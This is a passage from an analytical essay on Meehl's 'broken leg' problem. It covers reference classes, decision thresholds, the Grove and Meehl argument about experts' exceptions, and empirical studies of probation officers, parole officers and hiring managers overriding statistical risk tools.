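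Another response is to treat probabilities as degrees of belief, which can apply to a single person without reference to a group. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects most accounts of probability, not only the one based on frequencies, and that the accounts that escape it give no guidance about which probability to adopt. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, reaches a similar conclusion about medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors interpret probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan replies that the real difficulty remains, because doctors must still decide which objective considerations should determine those beliefs. For example, a doctor who has read both studies of depression must still choose whether to adopt a probability of 80%, 50% or something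 in between.

The problem is easier when the same conflict recurs often. A clinic that treats hundreds of patients who belong to both groups can count how many recover, which will show that at least one of the two figures is wrong for such patients. This kind of count isn't possible in a broken-leg case, because the fact is rare by definition.

### Three matching files

In a 1957 paper, Meehl describes a clinician who searches the records and finds only three files that match a patient's, far too few for a stable frequency. A formula based on a large group forecasts success. Meehl asks whether the clinician can ever be justified in saying that this patient's probability of success is below one half.

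To make sense of such a claim, Meehl appealed to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who distinguished two meanings of "probability". One is the frequency of an outcome in a long series of cases. The other, inductive probability, is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a conclusion. A jury that finds an accusation probable after hearing the evidence means the second, since it has no series of repeated trials from which to calculate a frequency. A statement about inductive probability can therefore be meaningful even without a table of frequencies to support it.

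It is harder to say what the new probability should be. Carnap studied formulas that combine a starting probability with the results of a few observed cases. One simple version treats the starting probability as the success rate in a number of imaginary cases and adds those cases to the real ones. Suppose the rule gives the patient a 0.75 chance of success, but all three patients in the matching files failed. If the 0.75 counts as four cases, the new probability is 3 successes out of 7, or 0.43. If it counts as 20 cases, the new probability is 15 out of 23, or 0.65. The three failures reverse the forecast only if the starting probability counts as fewer than six cases.

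The clinician cannot tell from the three files how many cases the general figure should count as. That depends on how much small groups of closely matched patients usually differ from the large group they come from. If they often differ widely, the clinician should give the three files a lot of weight. If they seldom do, the three failures are probably bad luck. The judgment therefore still depends on frequencies, but ones about groups of patients in general.

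A forecaster can therefore justify a probability below one half without a table for the patient's own group, but only with some other source of evidence. For Professor X, that source is everyone's experience of immobilised people, which puts the likelihood ratio far below the threshold on any reasonable estimate. For Jones, two careful clinicians could weigh the same files differently and end up on opposite sides of one half, and nothing in his case would show which was right.

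A clinician may see a particular rare fact only once in a career but still say "this one is different" twice a year, so a track record of such claims can help in judging the next one. At the end of his 1954 book, in a passage that Recht quotes, Meehl argued that these claims can themselves be counted. If the clinician's guesses on these occasions have been right less often than the table, others should ignore the clinician's feeling of certainty, and so "always the actuary will have the final word".

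Suppose a clinician predicted failure for 20 patients to whom the formula gave a 0.75 chance of success, and wrote down each prediction before the outcome was known. If the formula was right about these patients, about 15 of them should have succeeded, and the chance that nine or fewer did would be only about 0.4%. A result that low would be strong evidence that the clinician had noticed something real. Smaller differences take many more predictions to detect. It would take nearly 300 to distinguish with reasonable confidence between a true success rate of 0.57, at which the formula's forecast of success should stand, and one of 0.45, at which it should be reversed.

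The record also has a reference class problem, because it can combine different kinds of claims. A clinician's 20 exceptions might include five serious physical injuries and 15 theories about childhood, and a poor overall result could hide five correct predictions. Sorting the claims by type would reveal this but leave fewer cases in each type. For a new kind of claim with no record, the clinician has to rely on experience from elsewhere and arguments about mechanism.

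### When the forecast stands but the decision changes

A fact too weak to reverse a forecast can still improve it. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened, 0 means it didn't, and lower scores are better. Recht notes that the best forecast under this measure is the group's actual success rate. Suppose 57 of 100 patients like Jones do well. Forecasting 0.75 for each of them gives an average score of 0.278, and forecasting 0.57 gives 0.245. The clinician who lowered the forecast to 0.57 therefore made it more accurate, although anyone who recorded each forecast only as "success" or "failure" would see no change.

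Someone acting on a forecast must also consider how bad each kind of mistake would be. Recht's general formula chooses the option with the least average harm, given the success rate of people with the same recorded facts. Suppose a parole board thinks that releasing a man who reoffends is three times as bad as keeping in prison a man who would have stayed out of trouble. If p is the probability that a prisoner will stay out of trouble, the average harm is 3(1 − p) from releasing him and p from keeping him. Releasing him is better when 3(1 − p) is less than p, or when p is above 0.75.

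Now suppose a rule gives each of 100 prisoners a 0.80 probability of staying out of trouble. If the board releases them all, 20 would reoffend, for a loss of 60 units. Keeping them all would mean a loss of 80, so the board should release them. If the board then learns a fact about these men that lowers the probability to 0.60, the loss would be 120 units from releasing them and only 60 from keeping them. The board should now keep them, even though each man is still more likely than not to stay out of trouble. The fact has a likelihood ratio of 3/8, which is enough to reverse the decision, because that takes any ratio below 3/4, but too weak to reverse the forecast, which takes a ratio below 1/4.

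The relative harm of the two mistakes can also make a decision harder to reverse. If the board thought keeping a harmless man in prison was three times as bad as releasing a dangerous one, the cutoff would be 0.25, and a new fact would need a ratio below 1/12 to change its decision about a man whose probability was 0.80. Two boards could therefore agree on the rule, the new fact and the revised probability but disagree on whether to depart from the rule's recommendation.

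Doctors use the same reasoning. According to *Evidence based diagnosis*, a doctor compares the probability of disease after a test with thresholds for further action that depend on the severity of the disease, the risks of further testing and the side effects of treatment. A doctor can therefore be right to scan the patient with a 3% chance of a blood clot who lives a day's journey from the nearest hospital. If missing a clot is normally 20 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the cutoff is 1/21, or about 5%, and a patient at 3% goes home. If the distance makes a missed clot 50 times as bad, the cutoff falls to about 2%, and the same 3% justifies a scan. A hospital that wants to check whether its doctors improve on the rule's forecasts needs to record each doctor's probability estimate, because a decision to scan could reflect a higher estimate or a lower cutoff.

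## The argument that experts see too many exceptions

Nobody needs to know why an expert departed from a rule to work out how well the departures turned out as a group. Grove and Meehl used this fact to answer clinicians who cite the broken leg when they overrule a formula. For yes-or-no forecasts, their argument has four steps:

1. When the expert and the rule make the same forecast, both are right or both are wrong, so these cases give neither of them an advantage.
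2. When their forecasts differ, exactly one of them is right. An expert who was right in more than half of these disagreements would therefore have a higher overall hit rate than the rule.
3. In studies that compare the two, experts do not have the higher hit rate.
4. Experts are therefore not right in more than half of their disagreements with the rule.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl had stated the practical conclusion in 1989, when they wrote that clinicians who operate freely apparently identify "too many 'exceptions'".

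The expert's lead over the rule depends on how often they disagree and on who is right when they do. If they disagree in a share d of all cases, and the expert is right in a share a of those disagreements, then

expert's hit rate − rule's hit rate = d(2a − 1)

Suppose the expert and the rule disagree in 20% of cases and the expert's hit rate is 10 percentage points lower than the rule's. The expert is then right in only 25% of the disagreements. If they disagree in 40% of cases, the same gap means the expert is right in 37.5% of the disagreements.

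A tie means that the expert was right in exactly half of the disagreements, the same as the average result of settling each one by coin toss. Grove and Meehl conclude that experts' departures from the rule "tend to be incorrect". That follows for studies in which the rule did better, but a tie shows only that the departures did not improve accuracy.

### How well the premises hold up

The claim about agreements follows from arithmetic, as long as the expert and the rule both forecast every case. Grove and Meehl excluded studies that let clinicians reserve judgment on hard cases but required the rule to cover everyone.

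The argument still works when there are more than two possible outcomes, but the claim about disagreements needs a small change. Both forecasts can then be wrong, so the test is whether the expert is right more often than the rule. An expert choosing among three diagnoses might be right in 40% of the disagreements, the rule in 30% and neither in 30%. The expert would have the higher hit rate despite being wrong in most of the disagreements.

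The claim about the studies is less secure. Grove and Meehl classed almost half of their studies as ties, and a tie could include a gap in hit rates of nearly 10 points. If an expert's hit rate was 5 points higher than the rule's and the two disagreed in 20% of cases, the expert would have been right in 62.5% of the disagreements, but the study would still have been a tie. The clear results overwhelmingly favoured the rule, so experts in general are unlikely to have been right in most disagreements, but a particular group could have been. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes one comparison in which a pretrial risk score misclassified more defendants than judges deciding alone did.

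An expert's forecast can also change the outcome or determine who is observed. Staff on a psychiatric ward who expect a patient to become violent take precautions, and if these work, a good forecast looks like a mistake. In the Pennsylvania parole study, the interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to how parolees behaved. Their highest correlation with any outcome was 0.06, compared with 0.22 for a formula using three facts from the record. But researchers could follow only released prisoners. The board accepted the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases, so the interviewers may already have screened out the most dangerous men.

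Dawes and colleagues discuss both possibilities and reply that critics have to invent a new explanation for each study, without data to support it. This is a good reply to someone who rejects the whole literature, but it is weaker against someone who doubts a single parole study, where the selection is obvious. The best evidence comes from forecasts that could not have affected the outcome. In a 1976 experiment, bank loan officers studied the accounts of 60 firms, half of which had gone bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, while a formula classified 82% correctly.

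### Good overrides hidden among bad ones

The argument counts every disagreement between clinician and rule, but a clinician who cites the broken leg is defending only the disagreements prompted by a special fact. Grove and Meehl raised this objection themselves. They suspect that most disagreements come from reweighting the evidence or from inconsistency. If so, these could outweigh a small number of excellent broken-leg calls in the overall results.

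An invented example shows how this could happen. A rule is right about 700 of 1,000 people. An expert departs from it in 200 cases. In 20 of them the expert knows of a real broken leg and is right 18 times. In the other 180 the expert has only weighed the recorded facts differently and is right 72 times.

| | Cases | Expert right | Rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and rule agree | 800 | 590 | 590 |
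| Real broken legs | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Reweightings | 180 | 72 | 108 |
| Total | 1,000 | 680 | 700 |

The expert is right in only 45% of the 200 departures from the rule, so Grove and Meehl's conclusion is true of them as a whole, but it is wrong about the 20 broken legs. An expert who departed from the rule only for broken legs would gain 18 correct forecasts and lose 2, for a score of 716, while one who departed only to reweight would gain 72 and lose 108, for a score of 664.

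Telling this expert to stop looking for broken legs could therefore do harm. If the expert obeyed but kept reweighting, the score would fall from 680 to 664. Grove and Meehl recognized this danger. If research confirmed that broken-leg calls help, they wanted clinicians to learn that the equation usually does better than they do, and to override it only occasionally, for clear-cut broken legs.

The totals alone cannot distinguish this expert from one who is right in 45% of disagreements of every kind. If 82 of the reweightings had been right instead of 72, the expert and the rule would have tied, and the totals still would not have shown the 18 good calls. Sorting the overrides by the reason the expert recorded at the time would show them.

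Experts will sometimes mistake a reweighting for a broken leg, but in this example they can do so fairly often and still outperform the rule. Overriding the rule adds 0.8 correct forecasts on average when the broken leg is real and loses 0.2 when it is only a reweighting. An expert who overrode the rule for the 20 real broken legs and 40 mistaken ones would make 708 correct forecasts. The expert's advantage over the rule would disappear only at 80 mistaken ones, or four for every real one.

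There is good evidence that inconsistent weighting reduces accuracy. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who judged whether patients were neurotic or psychotic from their scores on a personality questionnaire. He then fitted an equation to each clinician's judgments. According to Bishop and Trout, in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, 26 of the 29 equations were more accurate than the clinicians they modeled. The clinicians saw only the scores, so none of them could have known about a broken leg. When they departed from their usual weights, they were more often wrong than right. Grove and Meehl note that the effect is small but that researchers have replicated it in 15 studies.

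Something similar happens in court, where judges do have information beyond the file. *Man and machine* reports that a model trained to predict judges' bail decisions did better than the judges at reducing crime. The judges released defendants with a 75% risk of committing a crime almost as often as those with a 48% risk. According to the review, this is because judges give too much weight to conspicuous information and often respond to noise.

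Dawes and colleagues describe a way to test whether an expert's judgment contains anything useful beyond a weighted sum of the facts. Researchers divide the judgments into random variation, a part that a weighted sum can reproduce, and a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition about patterns. Only the weighted-sum part has turned out to be related to the outcome, which Dawes and colleagues think explains why clinicians fail to improve on a formula's forecasts. But the method covers only facts that researchers have coded and given to the experts, which would not include a broken leg. The finding is strong evidence against reweighting those facts by intuition, but we can infer little from it about rare facts from outside the file.

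In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that separated broken-leg calls from other disagreements. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) proposes a statistical test for a closely related question, whether experts use valuable information that no algorithm could extract from the recorded facts. If two patients have identical records, a doctor who can reliably tell which one is more likely to recover must be using information that isn't in those records. The paper applies its test to emergency doctors and a common risk score for patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Its results support having experts work with an algorithm even when the algorithm is much more accurate than they are, as the rule is in the example with 1,000 cases.

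### Many rare facts and unequal mistakes

Defenders of expert judgment can also point out that facts that are rare individually may be common together, as Grove and Meehl accept. Suppose there are 50 different facts, each of which reverses the forecast for one person in 500. If they occur independently, about 95 of the 1,000 people will have at least one. An expert who identified all of these people and was right about 90% of them would score about 740, even after losing 36 correct forecasts through reweighting.

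This would be a clear improvement on the rule's 700, but experts have seldom achieved one. Either such people are less common than assumed here, or experts overlook or misread many of them, or experts lose even more accuracy by reweighting. The reply is weak where the experts had only the rule's own data, because they could not have discovered an unrecorded fact. In most of Grove and Meehl's studies, however, the experts had additional information. An interview is an obvious chance to learn something unusual about a candidate, yet Bishop and Trout report that admissions officers, employers and parole boards judge candidates less accurately after an unstructured interview than from the file alone.

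Another objection is that a yes-or-no score gives no credit for improving a probability without reversing the forecast. Scoring the probabilities solves this, and the argument can be adapted to any score that averages over cases. Cases with identical forecasts still cancel out, so if the expert's average is no better than the rule's, the expert's changes lost at least as much as they gained. This is different from saying that most of the changes were wrong, since an expert could make the forecast slightly worse in most cases and much better in a few.

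The same effect can arise when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose that in all 200 departures the expert treats a patient whom the rule calls healthy, and that 90 of these patients are ill. If leaving an ill patient untreated is three times as bad as treating a healthy one, the departures prevent 270 units of harm and cause 110. The expert is more useful than the rule despite having a lower hit rate.

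But this comparison is unfair because the rule classified patients as ill only when their probability of illness was above 0.50. If missing an illness is three times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff should be 0.25. With that cutoff, the rule might catch many of the same 90 patients without the expert. A fair comparison weighs errors the same way for the rule and the expert, and only the improvement that remains is evidence that the expert had extra information.

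### What the comparison takes for granted

Recht argues that the terms of Meehl's comparison account for much of its result. They include a short list of answers, shared data, scoring by averages, machine-readable facts and a future that resembles the past. They also require the same forecast for everyone with identical recorded facts. The choice of score then determines which procedure is best, a result Recht calls "metrical determinism".

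Requiring a single forecast for each group excludes broken-leg cases. If two professors have the same age, occupation and habits but one is in a hip cast, an observer who forecasts that only the other will go to the cinema breaks the terms of the comparison. Under Meehl's terms, the statistician should also know about the cast and would put the professors in separate groups. Giving the observer and the statistician the same facts is a sensible way to compare two methods of combining them. In practice, though, the clerk's table doesn't record casts. Only observation can settle how often experts have a decisive fact from outside the record and use it correctly.

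A statistical rule also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and this assumption can fail. Recht notes that medical risk assessments may remain unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Disagreeing with such an old rule is more reasonable than disagreeing with a new one. Grove and Meehl argue that a changing world also misleads clinicians, because their training and experience come from the past.

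Recht objects most strongly to scoring by averages, and he does not want the actuary to make the final decision. Doctors and judges often consider benefits to a person that the score leaves out. Those benefits can justify a different decision, but they give no reason to think the expert's forecast is more accurate.

### Combining the head with the formula, or improving the formula

The psychologist Benjamin Kleinmuntz was an early advocate of computers in diagnosis. Klayman and Kleinmuntz (2007), in *Benjamin Kleinmuntz (1930–2006)*, recall his 1963 article showing that computerised interpretation of personality tests was superior. In 1990 he published *Why We Still Use Our Heads Instead of Formulas*, a review calling for intuition to be integrated with formal methods. Dawes, Faust and Meehl answered in 1993 that people should use their heads to improve their models, instead of combining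 intuition with a model when making a forecast.

The few experiments in which experts could adjust a rule's output support the argument that experts see too many exceptions, because the experts did worse than the rule alone. Proponents also argued that a formula can include whatever clinicians believe it lacks, even a rating of how much an interviewer likes each candidate.

Local knowledge can enter a formula in the same way. A law school dean might say that college grades matter more at his school than elsewhere. Dawes and colleagues cite a 1980 study by Donald Rubin that used college grades and an admissions test to predict students' performance at 82 law schools. Rubin gave each school its own weights but moved them part of the way towards the average for all schools. These adjusted weights generally predicted new results better than either the school's own weights from the previous year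 or the overall average.

Improving the formula is the right remedy for reweighting and for common facts that the formula omits. It helps less with a broken leg, because a statistician may wait years for enough cases and the observer needs a forecast for this Friday. Free combination allows the 180 reweightings as well as the 20 broken legs. In the example, it would leave the expert at 680, compared with 700 for following the current formula.

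A narrower kind of combination avoids some of this difficulty. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* suggests that forecasters ask an expert how far the algorithm's forecast should move to reflect private information, meaning facts that the expert can see and the algorithm cannot, rather than ask for a complete forecast. An expert who gives a complete forecast has to weigh all the recorded facts again, which adds random error. The paper proves, in simplified mathematical models, that because of this error the narrower question leads to more accurate predictions.

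*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tested a similar idea in experiments on forecasting product demand. Participants who could see an algorithm's predictions tended to blend them with their own, which increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a later experiment, encouraging participants to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced error by 34%. This would be expected if the harm from reweighting had been outweighing the benefit of useful knowledge. The results support both Kleinmuntz's view that people have something to add at the moment of forecasting and the suspicion of Dawes and his co-authors that they add too much.

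### Why experts do not notice the cost

The expert in the example corrected 90 of the rule's 300 errors but also spoiled 110 of its correct forecasts. That record looks impressive to anyone who counts only the corrections. Grove and Meehl think clinicians concentrate on the errors they could have prevented and neglect the new ones they would make. They quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss".

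Forgetting is only part of the explanation. Bishop and Trout describe a study in which the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked people who bet on football to record their thoughts about the results. The gamblers spent more time on their losses than on their wins, but blamed the losses on flukes and took the wins at face value. A parole officer could likewise remember a failed override but blame it on the prisoner's bad luck in meeting an old friend.

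Experts never learn about many of their mistakes. A parole board that overrides a favourable forecast and keeps a man in prison cannot learn whether he would have stayed out of trouble, though it may hear about a new arrest if it overrides an unfavourable forecast and releases him. An admissions committee has the same problem with the applicants it rejects. Even clinicians who could find out what happened seldom check their forecasts years later, and Dawes and colleagues warn that those who do may misremember their predictions unless they wrote them down.

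Experts may accept all of this as a general truth and still make an exception for the case in front of them. Bishop and Trout call this attitude "epistemic exceptionalism" and blame it partly on overconfidence. In a 1977 experiment, people judged which causes of death were most frequent and gave the odds that they were right. When they put the odds at 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time, so feeling almost certain is a poor test of whether a fact is a broken leg.

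Prompt feedback has helped less than one might hope. In a 1965 study by Goldberg, judges learned immediately after each of 861 diagnoses whether they were right. They were still far less accurate than an equation that gave equal weight to four variables.

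## What happened when experts were allowed to override a rule

In most of the comparisons above, experts made their forecasts separately from the rule. Today a probation officer or hiring manager usually sees the rule's output first and then decides whether to follow or override it. Experts forecast better when they can see the rule's output, but they usually lose part of the benefit by departing from it.

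### The early experiments

In the 1960s Goldberg asked judges to tell neurotic from psychotic patients by their questionnaire scores, the same task as in his other studies, but let them see a rule's output. The rule added and subtracted scores, and was right about 70% of the time. The judges knew how accurate it was and were free to ignore it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that the judges improved slightly, but that each would have done better by always following the rule.

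In a similar test by Leli and Filskov in 1984, clinicians had to identify progressive brain dysfunction from the results of intelligence tests. A rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. Without it, inexperienced clinicians were right 63% of the time and experienced ones 58%. When they also saw the rule's output, the inexperienced clinicians improved to 68% and the experienced ones to 75%, still 8 points below the rule. If the experienced clinicians departed from the rule in 20% of cases, for example, they would have been right in only 30% of those cases.

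Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, asked participants to pick the winners of the National League's Most Valuable Player award between 1940 and 1961. The researchers told them, correctly, that among candidates who were not pitchers, the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. They chose a rule with this accuracy to match Goldberg's. Anyone who always followed the rule would have made 14 correct choices, and Dawes and colleagues report that both experts and non-experts averaged fewer. The non-experts did better than the experts, apparently because they used the rule more often.

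Some of the baseball experts may have remembered who won a particular award. That is close to a broken-leg case, because the memory settles the answer and the rule doesn't include it. The experts still did worse overall, which suggests that they also departed from the rule when they remembered nothing definite. The evidence for this is weak, because it relies on participants' own accounts of how they used the rule, and the "experts" were people who had done well on a test of baseball rules and terminology.

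The two clinical experiments could not have shown whether clinicians can spot broken legs, because the clinicians saw only the test results that the rule also used. Dawes and colleagues regretted that researchers had studied so few settings. Criminal justice records are more informative on both counts, because officers meet the people they assess and make thousands of overrides.

### Overrides in the US federal courts

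Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people supervised in the community by federal probation officers. Officers score each person on 15 risk factors. The total, from 0 to 18, puts the person at one of four risk levels (low, low/moderate, moderate or high), and the level determines how closely officers supervise them. An officer who thinks the level is wrong can change it with a supervisor's approval.

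Officers changed the level of 27,480 people, or 10.6%, and about 99% of the changes were upward. For 5.1% of people, the change was a discretionary override, which depends on an officer's reading of one case and requires a written justification. The rest were policy overrides, which apply because someone belongs to a listed category. Policy overrides for sex-offence convictions covered 4.8% of the whole sample, and those for the other categories (persistent violence, severe mental illness, and youth combined with a long criminal record) covered 0.7%. Only discretionary overrides are claims about a single case, so only they could be broken-leg cases.

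Studies of overrides usually measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Cohen and colleagues counted arrests within two years, excluding those for technical violations of supervision, and calculated the AUC for people with overrides before and after the change.

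| Kind of override | People | AUC of original levels | AUC of changed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Policy: sex offence | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy: other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

People with overrides were older than everyone else under supervision, had lower risk scores on average and were more often white. These differences do not distort the table, because each row compares two sets of levels for the same people.

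The fall to 0.51 for sex-offence overrides was almost automatic, because officers moved 93% of these people to the highest level, leaving nearly every pair tied. Such overrides work like a crude stop item, so their poor result is weak evidence about how well officers read individual cases. They were based partly on a belief that general risk tools might not work for people convicted of sex offences. However, Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) had found that a general tool in Canada predicted reoffending by this group with an AUC of 0.77, about as well as for other people. Later federal research also found that the American tool worked for them, and the courts changed their policy so that officers now complete a thorough background investigation before assigning a level.

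For discretionary overrides the loss was smaller. Out of every 100 random pairs, the officers' changes cost about four correct rankings.

The AUC has a weakness here because it depends only on the order of the people within the group. Suppose every person with an override was more dangerous than the score indicated, and officers moved them all up by one level. The officers would be right, but the order would hardly change, and so neither would the AUC. To see whether the officers were right, we need to compare these people with others who had the same original level and no override.

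Cohen and colleagues matched people who had discretionary overrides with people who had none but were similar in risk score, age, sex, race and judicial district. The arrest rates given here for the matched people are estimates based on the published regression results. They are ranges because the published figures are rounded.

| Original level | New arrests: discretionary override | New arrests: matched people, no override |
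|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | 6–7% |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | 16–18% |
| Moderate | 29.3% | 25–28% |

The officers seem to have noticed a real difference in risk, since the people they chose had slightly more new arrests at each level. But the difference was much too small to justify the change. They moved three-quarters of the low-risk people up to low/moderate, where 16–18% of the matched people had a new arrest. A low-risk person would belong there only if their odds of a new arrest were about three times those of other low-risk people, but the odds for the people the officers chose were less than 25% higher.

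The original levels also still predicted arrest among people with discretionary overrides, whose arrest rate rose from 7.4% to 20.6% to 29.3% across the three levels. If many of these people had been broken-leg cases, the group would have had high arrest rates at every original level. An earlier study of 58,524 federal assessments, *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, found that people with overrides had arrest rates similar to those of others at the same original level. Its data come from the first part of the same period, so it isn't independent confirmation.

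The officers' written reasons help explain these results. The most common, given in 25% of the discretionary overrides with coded reasons, was a substance abuse problem, which the tool already measures. More than half of the reasons concerned factors in the tool, such as criminal history, employment and the person's friends. Another 36% of discretionary overrides concerned matters that belonged under the policy categories, such as mental illness. Cohen and colleagues call both practices double-counting. They think many officers believed the tool gave too little weight to a factor like drug use, which would make these overrides reweightings. Some other reasons had nothing to do with risk. For example, a person who has to wear a location monitor creates more work for the officer.

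These records come closest to the kind of study Grove and Meehl found missing in 1996, which would separate broken-leg calls from other disagreements. But Cohen and colleagues did not calculate accuracy separately for each reason for overriding, so the 13,228 overrides could still include a few excellent ones.

### Whether closer supervision hides good overrides

An officer who moves someone to a higher level also supervises that person more closely, which may prevent crimes. A correct override could then look like a mistake, just as a correct forecast of violence on a psychiatric ward does when staff take precautions.

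Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate among people with overrides was 15.0% under both the original and the changed levels. This does not answer the objection, because both figures count the same arrests among the same people and would be equal however much crime the closer supervision had prevented.

Evidence from Georgia shows that the objection has to be taken seriously. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people on parole whom the state had randomly assigned to officers. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10 and recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision above that. The analysis covered 8,352 people whose scores were close to a cutoff between levels. Some officers override the algorithm more readily than others, so chance partly determined which of two similar people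 received an override. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of the override itself.

Moving people to closer supervision reduced the share who had a new arrest within three years, while moving them to lighter supervision had no significant effect. In the raw figures, 55% of the 1,254 people moved to closer supervision had a new arrest, compared with 62% of those whose officers followed the algorithm and 63% of the 941 moved to lighter supervision.

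Assamidanov and Powell suggest that officers sometimes identify factors that the algorithm leaves out. That may be true, but their result would also appear if closer supervision helped most people on parole and officers chose people for it at random. To show that the officers had useful knowledge, a study would have to find that closer supervision helped the people they chose more than it would have helped others with the same score. The downward overrides are slightly better evidence of knowledge, since the people moved down had less supervision and apparently did no worse. But there were only 941 of them, so the study could have missed a modest increase in arrests.

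Closer supervision is unlikely to explain all of the federal results. If it prevented a quarter of the new arrests among low-risk people with discretionary overrides, their arrest rate without it would have been about 10% instead of 7.4%, still well below the 16–18% at the next level. But if supervision did prevent some arrests, the officers could have noticed more than is apparent from the raw figures.

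The Georgia study also separates whether an override is an accurate forecast from whether it prevents crime, two questions that the federal study tends to merge. An upward override can be a poor forecast and still prevent crime. Whether it is a good decision depends on how else the officer could have used the time, because the same hours of supervision might have prevented more crime among people with higher scores.

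### Canadian and youth records

The Level of Service inventories are a family of tools that rate a person's risk of reoffending. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, studied overrides using records on 40,539 people in Ontario, Canada. Officers overrode the tool in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of these overrides raised the risk level. The changed levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

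Orton and colleagues say an evaluator might, for example, lower the risk level of someone who is high-risk according to the tool but physically incapacitated, which is almost literally a broken-leg case. But fewer than 400 of the roughly 6,200 overrides in Ontario lowered the level for any reason, so incapacity can explain only a small share of officers' overrides.

According to Cohen and colleagues, *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) covered 3,646 Canadians on probation or released from custody, and assessors overrode the tool for 237 of them (6.5%). Unusually, they lowered the risk rating more often (144 times) than they raised it (93). The AUC for these 237 people still fell. Excessive caution therefore cannot be the only reason overrides reduce accuracy, although 237 cases are too few to measure the loss precisely.

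Overrides are often more common for young people. In a 2016 Canadian study by Schmidt and colleagues, assessors overrode the tool for 74% of 204 young people who had committed sexual offences and 42% of 184 who had committed other offences. Every override raised the risk level, and the changed levels predicted reoffending less well in both groups. Assessors are very unlikely to have found a rare fact in about three-quarters of the sexual-offence cases. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) reports overrides for 32.5% of 597 young people in Quebec. Most were upward, and they did not improve accuracy. Several of the tool's own risk factors, including criminal history and friends, were associated with upward overrides, which is another sign that assessors were counting the same facts twice.

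The least unfavourable result for overrides comes from Ohio, where McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, studied about 11,000 young people. Officers overrode the tool in only 7% of cases. Accuracy fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. Ohio's officers may have chosen their exceptions better. The fall may also have been small because changing 7% of the risk levels can have only a small effect on accuracy measured across everyone.

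*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covered 21 studies of eight tools, in adults and young people. In studies that analysed people with overrides separately, the pooled AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it. That drop of about 0.08 lies between the federal figures of 0.04 for discretionary overrides and 0.15 for sex-offence overrides. An average that includes both kinds of override can make officers' judgments of individual cases look worse than they are.

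### Overrides that are not forecasts

An officer may raise someone's supervision level without disputing the forecast, just as a doctor may scan a low-risk patient who lives far from a hospital. If two people are equally likely to be arrested again, it makes sense to watch the one more likely to hurt someone, but that decision would count as an error when scored by arrests of any kind.

In Georgia, people whose officers overrode the algorithm upward had more earlier arrests for violence than those whose officers followed it (an average of 1.32, compared with 0.92), but fewer for property and drug offences. The algorithm already used arrests for violence, so the officers were giving them extra weight, perhaps because they cared more about preventing violence than about preventing arrests in general.

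In Canadian studies, Wormith and colleagues found that overrides reduced accuracy for every measure of reoffending they used, and Schmidt and colleagues found the same for violent, non-violent and sexual reoffending separately. This is evidence against the idea that overrides reflected real knowledge about severe crimes, since such knowledge should have improved predictions of those crimes.

Officers may also be protecting themselves. If someone under light supervision commits a serious crime, people will ask why the officer wasn't watching more closely, but nobody is likely to complain that a harmless person had to report too often. Cohen and colleagues note that many officers want to "err on the side of caution" with people convicted of sex offences. The direction of the overrides fits this explanation, since officers who were only correcting forecasts would presumably lower the risk level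 in more than 1% of their overrides.

Researchers have also found that officers override risk tools for reasons other than accuracy. Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, analysed 15,744 people in Quebec and found that overrides were rare and occurred in a few specific combinations of circumstances. They attribute the overrides to a perceived gap between predicting a person's risk and managing it. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, describes personal, professional and organisational pressures that lead pretrial officers to override a tool's recommendation.

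These motives weaken the case that officers forecast poorly, because some overrides counted as errors were never meant as forecasts. They also weaken the usual defence of overrides, that officers know facts missing from the tool's data.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hiring provides evidence from outside criminal justice that is not confounded by public safety or closer supervision. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test covered technical and cognitive skills, personality and responses to work situations, and an algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the ratings but did not require them to.

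The firms mainly wanted workers who would stay. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, and new workers spent several weeks of that time in paid training. After allowing for differences between locations and periods, Hoffman and colleagues found that introducing the test increased the average time workers stayed by about 25%, even though managers could ignore it.

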